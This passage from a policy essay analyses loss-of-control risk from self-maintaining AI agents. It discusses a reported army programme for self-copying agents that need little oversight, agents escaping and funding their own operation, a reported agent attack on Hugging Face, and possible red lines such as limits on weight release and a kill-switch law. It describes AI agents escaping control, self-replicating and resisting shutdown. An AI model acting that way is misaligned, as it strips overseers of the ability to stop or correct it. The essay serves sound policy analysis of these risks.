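Governments may also want something similar. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. In one scenario from a presentation to vendors, an agent on a laptop finds other targets on the same network and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The agents are meant to need little human oversight and to destroy themselves when finished. It isn't known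 whether a working version exists, but an army that wants this ability is unlikely to support a ban on it.

The usual reply is that delaying restarts and reducing their number would still help, even if a complete ban is impossible. In the example of monthly restarts, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster over ten years was about 70%. A rule that prevented three-quarters of the restarts would lower that to about 26%. A delay would also give banks and cloud companies time to improve their checks.

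This is a good reason to have a rule, but it weakens the claim about a point of no return. If three restarts a year are much better than 12, preventing more restarts still helps after the first one. People who accept the reply should describe self-maintaining agents as a risk that grows with their number, or say at what number recovery becomes impossible. Crawley and Tanaka's threshold is one such number, though nobody knows what it would be for real agents.

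Hayum's report has a similar tension. It warns of an irreversible loss of control if agents build resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, but also says that the United States must prepare for prevention to fail and must limit what the agents can do. That advice makes sense only if defence could still help after prevention fails. The warning and the advice are consistent if the irreversible stage comes some time after the first agent escapes, and the period in between may then be the most important to plan for.

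### Whether permanent files justify caution by themselves

Some people would say the permanence of files is reason enough for caution. A developer can correct the mistake of keeping a model private by publishing it later, but publishing can't be undone. This asymmetry applies to every model.

But this asymmetry doesn't show how much caution a particular model deserves, which depends on its capabilities. A rule based on permanence alone would treat a translation model the same as one that can guide someone through making a virus. CFG recommends tying release decisions to safety criteria that developers can test. Its tiered system would allow open release where it is safe and defer it otherwise. That seems better than counting the asymmetry equally against all releases.

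A defender of caution can reply that nobody fully knows a model's capabilities on the day of its release. The weights stay the same, but people build better harnesses and find new ways to use the model. Zhou and Freeman's agents, for example, improved just by inheriting notes. A model that narrowly passes a safety test today might fail a similar test in two years, when it is too late to withdraw it.

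This is a strong reason to leave a margin below a dangerous threshold. It is less persuasive for models far below one, because better notes won't give a small translation model a virologist's abilities. Caution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. The permanence of files doesn't settle how much weight to give precaution in general, which remains an open question.

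### Where each version would draw the line

In the misuse version of the argument, the red line would be the release or theft of weights, because the developer can then no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. The line would have to apply only to models with specified dangerous capabilities, so that it doesn't forbid harmless releases. It would also have to require good security, because a rule about release wouldn't prevent theft.

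A limit on open-weight releases would need wide international support. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, Hayum's report calls on the United States to lead an effort to restrict such releases. China would have to agree, since many of the best open-weight models come from there. CNAS interprets draft Chinese export controls from late 2026 as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its longtime support for open-weight models, so China's agreement may be less far-fetched than it was.

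The loss-of-control version would place the point of no return at unsponsored operation, because that is when an agent's survival stops depending on a sponsor's decision. But people may not notice unsponsored agents until there are many of them, so drawing the line there requires ways to detect them and someone to hold responsible. Hayum's report suggests stronger identity checks in payments and other systems, as well as liability for people who develop and release sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, but this would be difficult if only the agent had the key to the cryptocurrency wallet holding them.

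The combined version would draw the line at the ability to self-maintain. Before a model has this ability, the theft of its weights is mainly a misuse problem. Afterwards, a single theft could create a permanent supply of dangerous agents. As long as the developer has the only copies, it can remove the ability by deleting or retraining the model. Drawing the line here leaves a margin in case security fails, but it also forbids systems that might never have escaped. A narrower line would allow developers to study such models under strict security and forbid only their release.

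The choice of line makes a practical difference, as the table shows for several cases.

| Case | Release or theft of weights | Ability to self-maintain | Unsponsored operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a weak translation model | Crossed, unless the line is limited to dangerous capabilities | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| A thief stores a model that can help make a virus | Crossed | Not crossed, unless the model can also maintain itself | Not crossed |
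| A company keeps a model that could maintain itself on secure servers | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| An agent supports itself with inference that it buys | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| The US Army uses self-copying agents that erase themselves on time | Crossed if the copies carry weights that the enemy can save | Possibly crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No sign that it was crossed | Not shown | Not crossed |

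The army's agents would move into the last column if they failed to erase themselves and their operators couldn't reach them. An army has its own reasons to avoid this, since a weapon it can't stop might spread to its allies or its own networks. Governments that would refuse to ban self-copying agents might therefore agree to a limit on unsponsored operation.

The Hugging Face attack didn't clearly cross any of the three lines, although it is the most serious known case of agents acting outside human control. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. IT Brew reports that it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. Such a law could shorten an incident like the one in July, in which the developer owned the computers. It would do little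 about stolen weights or an agent that pays its own bills, because the developer's switch wouldn't be connected to either.
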